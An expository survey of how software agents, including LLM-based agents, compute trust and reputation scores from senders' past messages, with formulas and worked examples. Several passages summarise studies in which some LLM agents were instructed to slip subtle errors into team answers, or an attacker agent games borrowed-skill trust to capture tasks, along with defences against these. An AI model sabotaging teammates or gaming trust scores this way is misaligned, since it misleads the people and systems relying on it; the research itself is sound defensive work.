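# How past dealings decide which messages software agents accept: trust, reputation and affinity

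## What it means for an agent to accept a message

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. A multi-agent system is a group of such programs, often with different authors and owners, that coordinate by exchanging messages. An agent in such a group gets much of its information from other agents, such as that a fire is spreading on the far side of a building, that a price has moved, or that a piece of code passes its tests. Since the 1990s, researchers on computational trust have studied how an agent can use its past dealings with others to decide which of them to rely on. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, face the same problem.

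The sender is the agent that states something, and the receiver is the agent that decides what to do with the statement. In AgentSpeak, a language for programming agents that hold explicit beliefs and plans, a message has four fields: an identifier, the sender's name, a label for the kind of act (telling, asking, requesting an action, passing on a plan) and the content. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) defines step by step what a receiver does with each kind of message. The sender's name matters most here, because the receiver needs it to look up its past dealings with the sender.

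### Grades of acceptance

A receiver accepts a message when it lets the message change its belief, its answer or its action. Acceptance comes in degrees. The receiver may ignore the message, or record what the sender said without judging whether it is true. It may also partly adjust its belief, for instance from 50 to 70 per cent, or act on the message.

An agent can remember that a sender said something without believing it, and the early agent languages already distinguished the two. In the semantics that Labrou and Finin gave in 1994 to KQML, the first practical language for messages between agents, a "tell" is complete once the receiver knows that the sender believes the content, whether or not the receiver comes to believe it too. KQML and AgentSpeak both borrow from speech-act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats utterances as actions and separates what a speaker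 tries to bring about from what happens in the hearer. Vieira and colleagues note that when a speaker says the door is open, whether the hearer believes it depends on how the hearer is disposed towards the speaker.

An agent can also act on a message it doubts, or believe a message without acting on it. A receiver that gives a reported gas leak a one in ten chance of being real may still close the valve, because closing it unnecessarily does far less harm than a leak. Another receiver may be certain that a report is true and do nothing because none of its plans depend on it. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) similarly argue that trust comes in degrees but the decision to rely on someone is yes or no, with a threshold that depends on how much risk the agent is willing to take.

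### The acceptability test in AgentSpeak

An AgentSpeak agent checks whether a message is "socially acceptable" before it acts on the message or stores its content. At the start of a reasoning cycle, the agent picks one message, in an order of priority that the programmer supplies, and applies a function named SocAcc to the sender's name, the kind of act and the content. If the function returns false, the agent deletes the message and carries on. If it returns true and the message is a "tell", the agent adds the content to its beliefs with a tag that names the sender, and the new belief can set off one of its plans. The check comes this early because Vieira and colleagues think it may be wrong even to remember what some senders believe. For a request to do something, the natural test is whether the sender has enough power over the receiver, or whether the receiver wants to do the sender a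 favour.

The tag lets the agent use the sender's identity again after a message has passed the gate. A tag can name either another agent or the agent's own perception as the source of a belief, and a plan can require particular sources. For example, a rescue plan might start only if the agent itself has seen the drowning person, or only if two named witnesses have reported it. If a sender later withdraws a statement, the agent removes that sender's tag from the belief, and drops the belief if it has no other source.

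In one worked example, a robot in a helicopter tells the commander on the ground that a fire is spreading south. The commander's plan doesn't require the belief to come from a particular source, so once the commander accepts the message, it responds as if it had seen the fire itself and sends the nearest firefighting robot to that side of the building. If the programmer had written the plan for perceived fires only, the commander would still have believed the message but would not have sent a robot. An agent in this scheme either stores the content as a belief or doesn't, so any further caution has to come from its plans.

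SocAcc does not take past results as input. The programmer writes the function at design time, and in principle it does not change while the agent runs. A programmer could write one that looks up a stored history, and Vieira and colleagues suggest that more elaborate notions of trust could use the source tags. But their semantics has no step in which an agent finds that a sender was wrong and becomes less likely to accept that sender's later messages.

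### Why a receiver turns to the past

A receiver needs an opinion of senders because it often cannot check their statements itself. A reported fire may be out of its sight, or the check may take longer than the decision can wait. The receiver can judge any argument that comes with the message, but this requires knowledge of the subject, and a sender that knows more can offer a bad argument whose flaws the receiver misses. Counting how often the sender's earlier statements proved correct requires much less knowledge. To do this, the receiver needs judged outcomes, which are later verdicts on whether a message was right or useful. These verdicts can come from events, a test, a judge or a vote. The receiver also needs a track record, which is the stored sequence of a sender's past messages and their outcomes.

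Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, describes trust as a way for an agent that lacks information to generalise from experience. He concedes that decisions based on trust will often have worse results than well-informed ones, but they can still be better than no decision at all. The weakness of relying on a sender's record is that it describes the sender and not the statement at hand. A reliable sender's next message may be wrong, and a newcomer may be able to prove its claim.

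A receiver R gets yes/no reports and later learns the right answers. Sender A has made ten reports, 8 right and 2 wrong. Sender B has made two, both right. Sender C is new and has made none. B has the higher percentage of right answers, 100 against A's 80. But a sender that tossed a coin would get two out of two right in one case in four, and eight or more out of ten in only about one case in eighteen. B's record is therefore weak evidence of skill, and A's is considerably stronger. R has no evidence about C, but still has to decide what to do with C's first message.

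### Trust score, reputation and affinity

A trust score is one receiver's private estimate, from past dealings, of how reliable one sender is. R's score for A depends only on those ten reports, not on what anyone else thinks of A. Reputation is an estimate of a sender that agents share, or that one agent builds from several agents' reports. Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, describe reputation systems as pooling individual agents' assessments into a measure of global reliability. Affinity is a receiver's tendency to favour a sender because of past agreement, rapport or a shared group, whether or not the sender was right.

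When a receiver and its fellow agents are mostly right themselves, trust, reputation and affinity tend to coincide and are easy to confuse, but they can differ. For example, an agent might review code and declare each piece sound or faulty. Later tests confirm eight of its ten verdicts, but other agents on the project describe it as careless, and seven of the ten verdicts contradict the receiver's own conclusions. The receiver's trust score for the reviewer should be high, although the reviewer's reputation is bad and the receiver's affinity for it is low. With eight verdicts right and seven in disagreement, at least five were both right and contrary to the receiver's conclusion. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the receiver was wrong in all five. If it marks the reviewer down for disagreeing, it loses a source that would have corrected it in at least half of these cases.

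### Two senses of bias

Any of these estimates can incline a receiver to accept or reject a message before it has looked at the content. People readily call this a bias, a word with two senses. It can mean a prior expectation, which R holds because experience supports it and which improves R's decisions on average, or a distortion that makes them worse.

The same score can help or mislead the receiver, R, depending on how well it fits the sender, A, on the question at hand. Suppose R gives A a score of 0.8, and A is in fact right eight times in ten on yes-or-no questions. R's own guesses are right six times in ten, and its errors are independent of A's. In 100 questions the two will disagree about 44 times, and A will be right in about 32 of those cases, or 73 per cent, so R does well to lean towards A. If A then starts reporting on a subject where it is right only half the time, the two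 will disagree about 50 times in 100, and A will be right in only about 20 of those cases. R would now do better to follow its own guess, but if it still relies on the old score of 0.8, it will follow A.

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe both too much and too little trust as errors. An over-confident agent may overrate the other agent, or it may rate the other correctly but accept too much risk, in which case correcting the rating will not help. An under-confident agent passes over good partners, waits for more evidence than it needs and wastes effort on checks. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust is at the right level when more evidence about the other agent would not improve the decision enough to justify gathering it. By that standard, R may reasonably stop checking A's routine reports, even though it expects one in five to be wrong.

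### From Marsh's thesis to language models

Marsh's thesis at the University of Stirling turned trust into a quantity that a program could store and reason with. He distinguishes three kinds. Basic trust is an agent's general readiness to trust, formed by all its experience. General trust is its trust in a particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent for a given purpose. Marsh, for example, would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. In the running example, R has only basic trust to rely on when dealing with C, and it needs a new estimate of situational trust when A moves to an unfamiliar subject.

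All three values run from −1 up to, but not including, +1. Zero may mean only that the two agents have never met, or that R has reached no view either way. A value of −1 means complete distrust, which is a judgement about a known agent with a history. Marsh excludes +1 because an agent with blind trust no longer considers the other at all, and for him trust involves consideration. He interprets the values as subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour, although probabilities cannot be negative. Agents with the same history can also arrive at different values, because Marsh's optimists use the best of their past experiences with another agent and his pessimists use the worst. The agents in the thesis cooperate when situational trust passes a threshold. Deciding whether to believe a message is closely related to deciding whether to cooperate, and one of the definitions Marsh cites, from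 the psychologist Rotter, describes trust as an expectation that another's word can be relied on.

Castelfranchi and Falcone objected to reducing trust to a single number. They had already described trust as a bet on another agent in *Principles of trust for MAS*, and in 2000 they argued that the odds of the bet depend on a set of beliefs about that agent, above all that it is competent and willing. In their example, an anxious father wants to know about the character of the boy who accompanies his daughter, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her. They still compute a degree of trust, based on how strongly the agent holds each belief. These beliefs can come from personal dealings, observation, reasoning, stereotypes and reputation. The full account followed in their book *Trust Theory* (2010). Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues, who built a formal logic on the same ideas,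 likewise complain that most models lose important properties of trust and reputation by reducing them to a number.

In the running example, A's two errors may come from a noisy sensor, or A may lie whenever it benefits from lying. R's count is the same in both cases, but if A stands to gain from the next answer, R should treat the two kinds of sender very differently. However, R sees only outcomes, not intentions. Vieira and colleagues raise a similar problem about the semantics of agent languages, where there is in general no principled way to attribute beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary piece of software. A cognitive account requires the information that a receiver is least likely to have, which partly explains why plain counts have remained attractive.

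In an LLM agent, a large language model reads messages, keeps some memory and chooses actions. The agent's history with a sender commonly reaches the model as text, such as a transcript of earlier exchanges or a note that A has been right eight times and wrong twice. The model reads this along with the sender's name, the tone of the message and any argument the sender offers, and no programmer has set how much weight each gets. If R is an LLM agent, it might weigh the counts sensibly. It might also accept B's message because "never wrong" reads better than "wrong twice", or ignore both records in favour of a well-written explanation from C. Only experiments can show which it does. A developer who does not want to leave this to the model can compute the score in ordinary code and drop messages from low-scoring senders before the model reads them, which adds a memory of past dealings to AgentSpeak's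 gate.

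## How a trust score is computed from past messages

To compute trust scores in ordinary code, a developer needs a rule that turns a sender's track record into a number. Dividing correct messages by total messages ranks B above A on the basis of two answers and gives C no score. Better rules start every sender at a neutral value and adjust it after each judged outcome. They differ in how much one outcome changes the score and how long its effect lasts.

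### Counting right and wrong messages

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, take such a rule from textbook statistics. Suppose that A's statements are right with some fixed probability p, which R does not know. Before the first message, R treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of seeing r right and s wrong messages is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, so after seeing them R should believe in each value of p in proportion to that expression. The resulting curve is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean serves as the score:

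score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every sender begins with one imaginary right message and one imaginary wrong one. In the running example, A has 8 right messages and 2 wrong ones, so it scores 9/12, or 0.75. B has 2 right and none wrong, so it scores 3/4, also 0.75. C scores 1/2.

A and B have the same score, but A's is more certain. The standard deviation of the curve is the square root of score × (1 − score) / (r + s + 3), which is 0.12 for A and 0.19 for B. One more error would lower A's score to 0.69 and B's to 0.60. A receiver that stores only the score of 0.75 loses this information, so it should store the two counts and compute the score when needed.

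Jøsang and Ismail designed the rule for online marketplaces, where a central service collects ratings from many buyers, but the arithmetic works equally well for one receiver's private counts. A half-useful message can add 0.5 to each count, and a message that a lot depended on can count as several. For display, Jøsang and Ismail rescale the score to run from −1 to +1, so a newcomer like C has a score of zero.

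The derivation assumes that p stays fixed, but a sensor can fail, and the owner of a software agent can replace its model overnight. After such a change, most of the evidence in R's counts describes how the sender used to behave.

### Letting old evidence fade

A trust score based on plain counts reacts more slowly to new messages as the number of past messages grows. After 50 correct messages the score is 51/52, or 0.98, and after k errors in a row it is 51/(52 + k), so it takes 50 errors to bring the score down to 0.5. A receiver that follows any sender scoring above one half would accept all 50 of those false messages, and a sender that knows this can exploit it.

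Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, to handle senders whose behavior changes. R multiplies both of its counts by λ before adding a new outcome, so an outcome i messages old has weight λ^i. R still stores only two numbers. Forgetting also limits how much credit a sender can build up. If A is always right, its count of right messages approaches 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9 this limit is 10, so A's score can never pass 11/12. With λ = 0, only the latest message counts and the best possible score is 2/3. In one worked example, a sender earns 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones, and its score ends exactly at neutral if nothing is forgotten. With strong forgetting, the score settles at its new level within a few ratings, though at a less extreme value.

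An exponential moving average is simpler still, because R keeps a single number per sender and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

new score = old score + a × (outcome − old score)

After each message, the trust score moves a fixed fraction, a, of the way toward the outcome, which is 1 for a correct message and 0 for a wrong one. If a is 0.1 and the score starts at 0.5, 50 correct messages in a row raise it to 0.997. Each wrong message after that cuts the score by a tenth, so seven in a row lower it to 0.48.

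A moving average with rate a fades old evidence as fast as counts with a forgetting factor of 1 − a. If the moving average starts at 0.5, it equals 0.5 + a × (r − s)/2, where r and s are the faded counts of good and bad messages, so it crosses one half at the same message as the score computed from those counts. The two scores treat a short record differently because only the counts show how much evidence there is.

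| Rule | A, both errors first | A, both errors last | B | C | Straight errors to fall below 0.5 after 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 51 |
| Counts with forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Moving average with rate 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 7 |

A score that reacts quickly to change also keeps fluctuating when the sender stays the same. Suppose a sender is right 80 per cent of the time and does not change. Under plain counts, the typical error of its score shrinks to about 0.02 after 500 messages. Under a moving average with rate 0.1, the typical error stays at about 0.09 however long the record grows, so R will see the score drift between roughly 0.7 and 0.9 and may wrongly conclude that the sender has changed. A rate of 0.02 cuts the typical error to 0.04, but R then needs 25 straight errors instead of 7 to drop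 a sender that had been right 50 times. No rate suits every sender, and Jøsang and Ismail advise choosing the factor by how quickly one expects the sender to change, which a receiver often cannot know in advance.

### Weighing senders against one another

All these rules score each sender separately. When several senders answer the same question, R can instead weigh them against one another, which can give it a guarantee that does not depend on any sender having a fixed probability of being right. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) consider a receiver that answers a series of yes-or-no questions using a pool of predictors. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1. In each round, R adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. When R is wrong, it multiplies the weight of every predictor that was wrong by a fixed factor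 below 1, such as one half.

Littlestone and Warmuth prove that R's mistakes never exceed a constant times the sum of the best predictor's mistakes and the logarithm of the size of the pool. With halving, the constant follows in a few lines. Let there be n senders, so that the total weight starts at n. Whenever R makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight stood behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. A sender that made m mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m, and its weight cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms of (1/2)^m ≤ n × (3/4)^M gives

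M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log2 n)

where 2.41 is 1/log2(4/3). With 16 senders, the best of which errs 10 times, R makes at most 33 mistakes, whether the series has a hundred questions or a million. The result holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even one that an opponent has picked to cause trouble. Adding senders costs little, since doubling the pool adds at most two or three mistakes to the bound.

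The bound is much weaker when even the best sender errs often. If it errs in 300 of 1,000 rounds, the formula's limit on R's mistakes is above 700, which is worse than guessing. Littlestone and Warmuth improve on this with a version in which R follows one sender picked at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable factor, R's expected error rate in the long run then comes as close as one likes to the best sender's. They also give a version for senders whose reliability changes, in which no weight can fall below a set minimum. A sender that did badly for a long time can then regain influence quickly once it becomes the best, much as it can under a forgetting factor.

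All of this assumes that every sender answers every question and that R learns afterwards whether each of them was right. The running example doesn't meet that condition, because A has answered ten questions and B only two. A's weight would be halved twice, to 1/4, while B would keep its full weight of 1 only because it has answered fewer questions. Many receivers have even less information, because they see an outcome only for the message they acted on. If R sends a robot where A reported a fire, it learns whether A was right but may never learn whether B's report of another fire was true. The proof doesn't cover that case, and R would have to act on messages from low-scoring senders occasionally to find out whether they have improved.

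### What LLM systems store and update

Recent systems built from LLM agents reuse these ideas. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent in a team a score that starts at 0.5. The agents draft answers to a question, usually exchange messages and revise, and a coordinating language model then writes the team's answer with the agents' scores in front of it. Afterwards the team receives a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of that answer, and each agent receives a contribution score for its share in producing it. The published update is

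new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

with η a small learning rate. Where agents answer without talking to one another, the contribution is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory: the average change in the reward when one adds this agent's answer to each possible group of the others. Where they do talk, a separate language model reads the conversation and divides up the credit.

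The multiplication resembles the weighted majority algorithm, but here the verdict is on the team's answer and affects an agent's score only through that agent's share of the contribution. The change in score can therefore have little to do with whether the agent's own answer was right. In one of the example rounds that Ebrahimi and colleagues print in their appendix, the correct option was B and the team answered C. An agent that answered C throughout kept its score of 0.51. Another answered B at first and through three exchanges, but lost about 2 per cent of its score because the judging model assigned it 40 per cent of the contribution. The printed numbers do not quite fit the published formula, under which every contributor to a failed answer would lose some of its score. They fit a rule that counts an agent's contribution only as far as it differs from an equal share, with a learning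 rate of about 0.1. At that rate, an agent with double an equal share of the blame would take about 34 failed rounds to lose half its score, compared with one under the halving rule.

The main tests used teams of five small models, two faithful and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. The most direct comparison is with the same coordinator without the scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 models from 65 to 75.5 per cent, and that of a team of Llama 3.2 models from 23 to 43 per cent. Most other combinations of model and task gained between 5 and 51 percentage points, though one lost 7. When the agents did not communicate with each other, weighting their answers by score instead of equally raised the share of fully correct answers by only 2 to 6 percentage points on three sets of mathematical questions.

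Credibility scoring had mixed results against simple majority voting. It did better on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics but worse on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to mistakes in assigning contributions when the reasoning is long, mistakes that voting cannot make. Voting did surprisingly well given that three of the five voters were saboteurs. This is partly because the attack was fairly mild, as the saboteurs sometimes gave in to the faithful agents and switched to the right answer. The scores also depend heavily on the judging model. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen2.5 team's accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 54 per cent.

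Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, judge each sender's own answer and keep a richer record. Their system has a central model, which is the receiver, and several peer models, which are the senders. It turns each question into a vector φ of length 1, so that questions calling for similar skills have similar vectors. For each peer it stores a square matrix M, which starts at zero. After each question it updates the matrix by

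M ← γ × M + η × c × φφᵀ

where c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, γ is a decay factor just like λ above, and η sets the size of the step. To score a peer on a new question, the system computes φᵀMφ with the new question's vector. Written out, this is a sum over all past questions of +1 or −1, faded by age and multiplied by the squared similarity between the old question and the new one. It is the faded count of right minus wrong messages again, except that a right answer about algebra now counts for much on an algebra question and for little on a question about history.

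The central model can use these scores in three ways. It can send the question to the peer with the highest score, or let the peers vote with their scores as weights. It can also judge every answer itself while the system adds a vector derived from the answering peer's matrix to the model's internal activations, which biases its judgement for or against that peer. This third method also uses a separate matrix that records which peers tend to be right together.

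Feng and colleagues tested the system with three peers on six benchmarks outside the subjects it had trained on. Picking a peer at random gave 54.9 per cent correct answers, always using the best single peer 57.5, and majority voting 59.1. Routing by the stored scores reached 60.7, and weighted voting reached 60.9 to 61.0, depending on the central model. When the central model judged the answers itself, its accuracy was 56.0 to 60.0 per cent without the memory and 59.9 to 61.3 per cent with it. The gains over majority voting are small, but there was little room for improvement. Even knowing in advance which peer was best on each part of the benchmarks, and always choosing it, would have given only 60.8. The system also received the correct verdict on every peer after every question, a generous condition that the weighted majority algorithm also requires. Accuracy fell when Feng and colleagues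 withheld some of the verdicts.

Feng and colleagues also deliberately made the peers' records unreliable. On 2,685 questions, they found the cases where the peer that was usually strongest on that kind of question was right and another peer was wrong, and swapped the two answers in a chosen share of them. Without the memory, and with 90 per cent swapped, the smallest central model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept favouring the same peer as before and got 46.2 per cent right. The memory raised this to 71.1 per cent. With 50 per cent swapped, the memory made four of the five central models worse, by 2 to 4 points. They argue that the memory faithfully reflects an ambiguous history, but this seems to understate a flaw in the design. When the record is mixed, the central model should decide by the content of the answers, yet the memory led these four models to choose the same peer for between 1,700 and 1,900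 of the questions.

### When a sender's skill varies by task

The training data of Σ-Mem show why Feng and colleagues tie each score to the kind of question. They list how often each peer was right, in per cent:

| Task | Gemma-3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.0 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 12.8 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| Programming | 25.9 | 8.1 | 17.7 |
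| All questions | 40.1 | 51.8 | 46.9 |

A receiver with one score per sender would rank Phi-4-mini first, although it is the worst of the three at both mathematics and programming. Following it on every task gives 52 per cent right answers, while following the best peer for each task gives 64 per cent. Marsh's situational trust already allowed for these differences by giving each purpose its own value. But separate scores split the evidence. If R's ten verdicts on A cover five subjects, each score rests on about two verdicts and is as uncertain as B's.

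*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies a compromise between scoring each skill separately and giving an agent a single global score. An agent's score for skill k is a weighted average of its results on all skills, where results on k count in full and results on a related skill count at a fraction β. Setting β to 0 gives separate scores, and counting all skills in full gives a global score. Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents and 4 skills and measured regret, the gap in true ability between the best agent for a task and the agent selected using the scores. When the agents differed strongly and each had only one trial per skill, including results from related skills cut average regret from 0.176 to 0.107. Separate scores worked as well once there were more trials, and a global score was good enough when the agents were much alike. Including results from unrelated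 skills did slight harm.

Xia and Wang measured how much it helps to choose agents by app, using published results of 14 LLM agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone-style apps. Sending all 168 tasks to the agent with the best overall average gives a mean score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app gives 0.784, and choosing the best for each task, which nobody could do in advance, gives 0.933. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain from choosing by app shrank from 0.041 to 0.010. Some of the larger gain may be luck, because Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app and measured its score on the same runs, so the result could not fall below the score of the best overall agent. They consider the benefit real, but small in this pool because agents that do well in one app mostly do well in the others. They expect a larger benefit in markets with more specialised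 agents.

Borrowing also lets a sender gain trust in one skill by succeeding at another. Xia and Wang add an attacker to the pool that is perfect at the notes app but has never attempted a phone task and cannot do one. Its phone score therefore consists only of borrowed evidence. After B perfect note-taking runs, the score is (β × B × 1) / (β × B), which equals 1 for any B and β above zero. A single easy success gives the attacker a perfect phone score, and R sends it all the phone tasks. At β = 0.1, which they had recommended as a cautious setting, regret on these tasks rises from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of easy runs does not help, because the first is enough. Basing the amount of borrowing on the measured correlation between the skills also fails, because honest agents that are good with notes do tend to be good with phones.

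Only one of the four defences tested brought the regret back to zero. It bars an agent from borrowing evidence for a skill until the agent has at least one direct result in that skill. The attacker can get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needs 64 perfect note-taking runs to outweigh the failure. With two or more failures, 64 runs were not enough.

The attack takes so little effort partly because this weighted average has no neutral starting value. If the average included Jøsang and Ismail's two imaginary messages, one borrowed success at a tenth of its weight would lift the attacker's phone score from 0.50 to 0.52, and 24 of them would lift it to 0.77. Xia and Wang did not include these messages among their defences. They would not stop a patient attacker, but the attacker would have to work for each increase, and honest newcomers would keep some borrowed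 credit. Under the rule that works in Xia and Wang's tests, an agent with an excellent record in a neighbouring skill gets no benefit from that record on its first task in a new one, when R has no other evidence about the agent.

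## What counts as evidence about a sender

A receiver can estimate a sender's reliability by counting the sender's right and wrong messages, but often it has no record of which were right. It may record only which messages it accepted, or which agreed with its existing beliefs. A developer can put either count into the same formulas and get what looks like a trust score, but the score will measure acceptance or agreement rather than reliability.

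### Acceptance, agreement and judged outcomes

Acceptance is the weakest evidence, because it is R's own decision. Suppose R accepts every message from a sender that scores at least 0.5, and counts each accepted message as a success. The newcomer C scores 0.5 on Jøsang and Ismail's formula, so R accepts its first message and C's score rises to 0.67. After ten messages C has a score of 0.92, even if it chose the content of every message at random. Acceptance is more informative when R inspects the content first, or when other agents decide whether to accept. The evidence is then as good as their judgement of the content.

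A sender's agreement with R's beliefs is some evidence that the sender is reliable, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much. Suppose R thinks a sender is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, or to answer by flipping a coin. The sender then asserts a claim that R gives a probability of 0.8. A reliable sender would assert it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, since either the claim is true and the sender is right, or the claim is false and the sender is wrong. A coin-flipper would assert it with probability 0.5. R's trust that the sender is reliable therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or 0.60. If R had instead given the claim a probability of 0.2, a reliable sender would have asserted it with probability 0.26. The same message would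 then have lowered R's trust to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 0.34.

When the outcome has been judged, R no longer needs its own opinion of the claim. A right answer raises trust in the sender to 0.9 / 1.4, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1 / 0.6.

| What R learns | Trust that the sender is reliable (0.50 before) |
|---|---|
| The claim was right | 0.64 |
| The sender asserts a claim R thought 80% likely | 0.60 |
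| The sender asserts a claim R thought 50% likely | 0.50 |
| The sender asserts a claim R thought 20% likely | 0.34 |
| The claim was wrong | 0.17 |

R also revises its belief in the unlikely claim, which rises from 0.20 to 0.37 even though R now trusts the sender less. This is rational because R's new trust is the average of the two figures for judged outcomes, weighted by how likely R now thinks the claim is to be true.

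How much R can learn from a sender's agreement depends on how good R's own beliefs are. If R gives its favoured answer 80 per cent and is right that often, it needs about three messages without outcomes to learn as much about a reliable sender as it would from one judged outcome, measured by the average logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. If R is right only 60 per cent of the time, and knows it, it needs almost thirty. The method fails when R is overconfident. If R is 80 per cent confident on every question but right only half the time, a reliable sender will agree with it in about ten messages out of twenty, and those twenty messages will lower R's trust from 0.50 to 0.07.

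### Belief-based updating in simulations

von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call the two methods outcome-based and belief-based updating. They study a belief-based model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which considers every possible reliability from 0 to 1 instead of just two. A reliability below one half belongs to a sender whose word is evidence for the opposite. If P is R's current belief in a claim h, and m is the average reliability that R expects of the sender, then after the sender asserts h

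new P = m × P / (m × P + (1 − m) × (1 − P))

R also multiplies the weight of each possible reliability x by x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Reliabilities above one half gain weight if R already thought the claim more likely true than false, and lose weight if R thought it more likely false.

A single update of this kind is sound, but a chain of updates about the same question is not. In the example of the reliable sender and the coin-flipper, suppose R starts undecided about the claim, and the sender makes three separate observations and reports yes, yes and no. If R considers all three reports together, its trust in the sender is 0.26, because a reliable sender would rarely contradict itself. If R instead updates after each report and keeps only its latest belief and trust, its trust ends at 0.37, or at 0.40 if the "no" comes first. The second "yes" raises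 R's trust because it matches R's belief, but R holds that belief only because the same sender said "yes" before, so the match is not independent evidence that the sender is reliable.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested Olsson's rule on isolated agents that each received ten reports, with a thousand runs for each setting. The agents began by expecting the source to be right about two times in three. Some updated their trust and others kept it fixed. Both kinds ended with about equally accurate beliefs, though the updating agents were slightly less accurate when the source was right much more than half the time. Neither kind did well when the source was usually wrong, although Olsson's model can represent such a source. An agent that begins with mild trust comes to believe a consistent liar, and then takes each further lie as evidence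 that the liar is reliable. Updating worked somewhat better when the agents knew beforehand how often claims of that kind were true.

von Sydow and colleagues went on to simulate groups of 50 agents over 50 rounds, with a claim that was always true. In each round an agent had a one in ten chance of receiving a report from the world. Some agents also passed on beliefs that had become strong enough, while others got the same reports from the world but did not communicate. When the world's reports were right 66 per cent of the time, the agents that both communicated and updated their trust were the quickest to believe the truth, and were clearly ahead after 20 rounds. Communicating agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the updating groups had settled on the wrong answer or split into opposed camps, which their trust scores then held in place.

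The paper argues that isolated agents with fixed trust would do best in the very long run, though it did not simulate this. When trust is fixed, an agent's belief never changes how it counts the next report, so a "no" exactly cancels a "yes" in whatever order they arrive. An agent whose source is right more than half the time must therefore end up close to certainty.

One argument for belief-based updating is that receivers often never learn whether a message was true. A pregnancy test is confirmed or refuted within months, but a witness report or a claim about a distant event may never be. The receiver must then either use its existing beliefs to update its trust in the sender or leave that trust fixed. Speed can matter too, since an agent deciding whether to flee from a tiger benefits from reaching a firm belief quickly, even if a slower method would eventually be more accurate. Von Sydow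 and colleagues found the balance hard to strike and report that they did not fully agree on what their results meant.

People do update in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed participants short claims from named sources, such as a nurse or a drug addict recommending either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Participants revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was, and how reliable the source seemed affected how far the claim persuaded them. Although people do this naturally, their judgments of a source may still be wrong.

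The calculations and simulations suggest that agreement is reasonable evidence for a software receiver R only if R formed its belief without the sender's help and has some independent check on how often its beliefs are right. R can form its belief independently by writing down its own answer before it reads the message. If R has no independent check on its accuracy, keeping its trust fixed is safer, because updating trust gained little in the isolated tests and did lasting damage in some of the groups.

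### Senders that never get a second hearing

R often sees judged outcomes only for messages it accepted. This selective feedback makes undue distrust permanent, because once R underrates a sender and stops accepting its messages, it no longer gets the evidence that would correct the score. If R overrates a sender, by contrast, it keeps accepting messages, and the errors in them lower the score.

The chance of this happening to a good sender is easy to calculate. Suppose R uses Jøsang and Ismail's formula, accepts messages only when the score is at least 0.5, and sees outcomes only for the messages it accepts. The score, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), is at least 0.5 exactly when the number of right messages, r, is at least the number of wrong ones, s. R's decision therefore depends only on the sender's lead, r − s. The lead follows a random walk that starts at 0, rising by one with each right message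 and falling by one with each wrong message. Once it reaches −1, R accepts no more messages, so the lead stays there.

Now let x be the chance that the lead ever drops one below its present value, for a sender that is right 80 per cent of the time. With probability 0.2 the next message is wrong and the lead drops at once. With probability 0.8 it is right, so the lead is one higher and must then drop by one twice, which has probability x². Therefore

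x = 0.2 + 0.8x²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.25. The lead grows by 0.6 per message on average, so it has some chance of never dropping below its starting point, which rules out 1. R therefore has a 0.25 probability of shutting out a sender that is right four times in five.

The chance that R shuts out a sender that is right more than half the time is the sender's error rate divided by its success rate. This chance is 11 per cent for a sender that is right 90 per cent of the time and 67 per cent for one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Most of the risk comes from the first message, which accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points in the example. R's opinions also end up too low on average. If R deals with many senders that are all right 80 per cent of the time, their scores will average about 0.69 in the long run, because the quarter that R shut out keep scores below 0.5.

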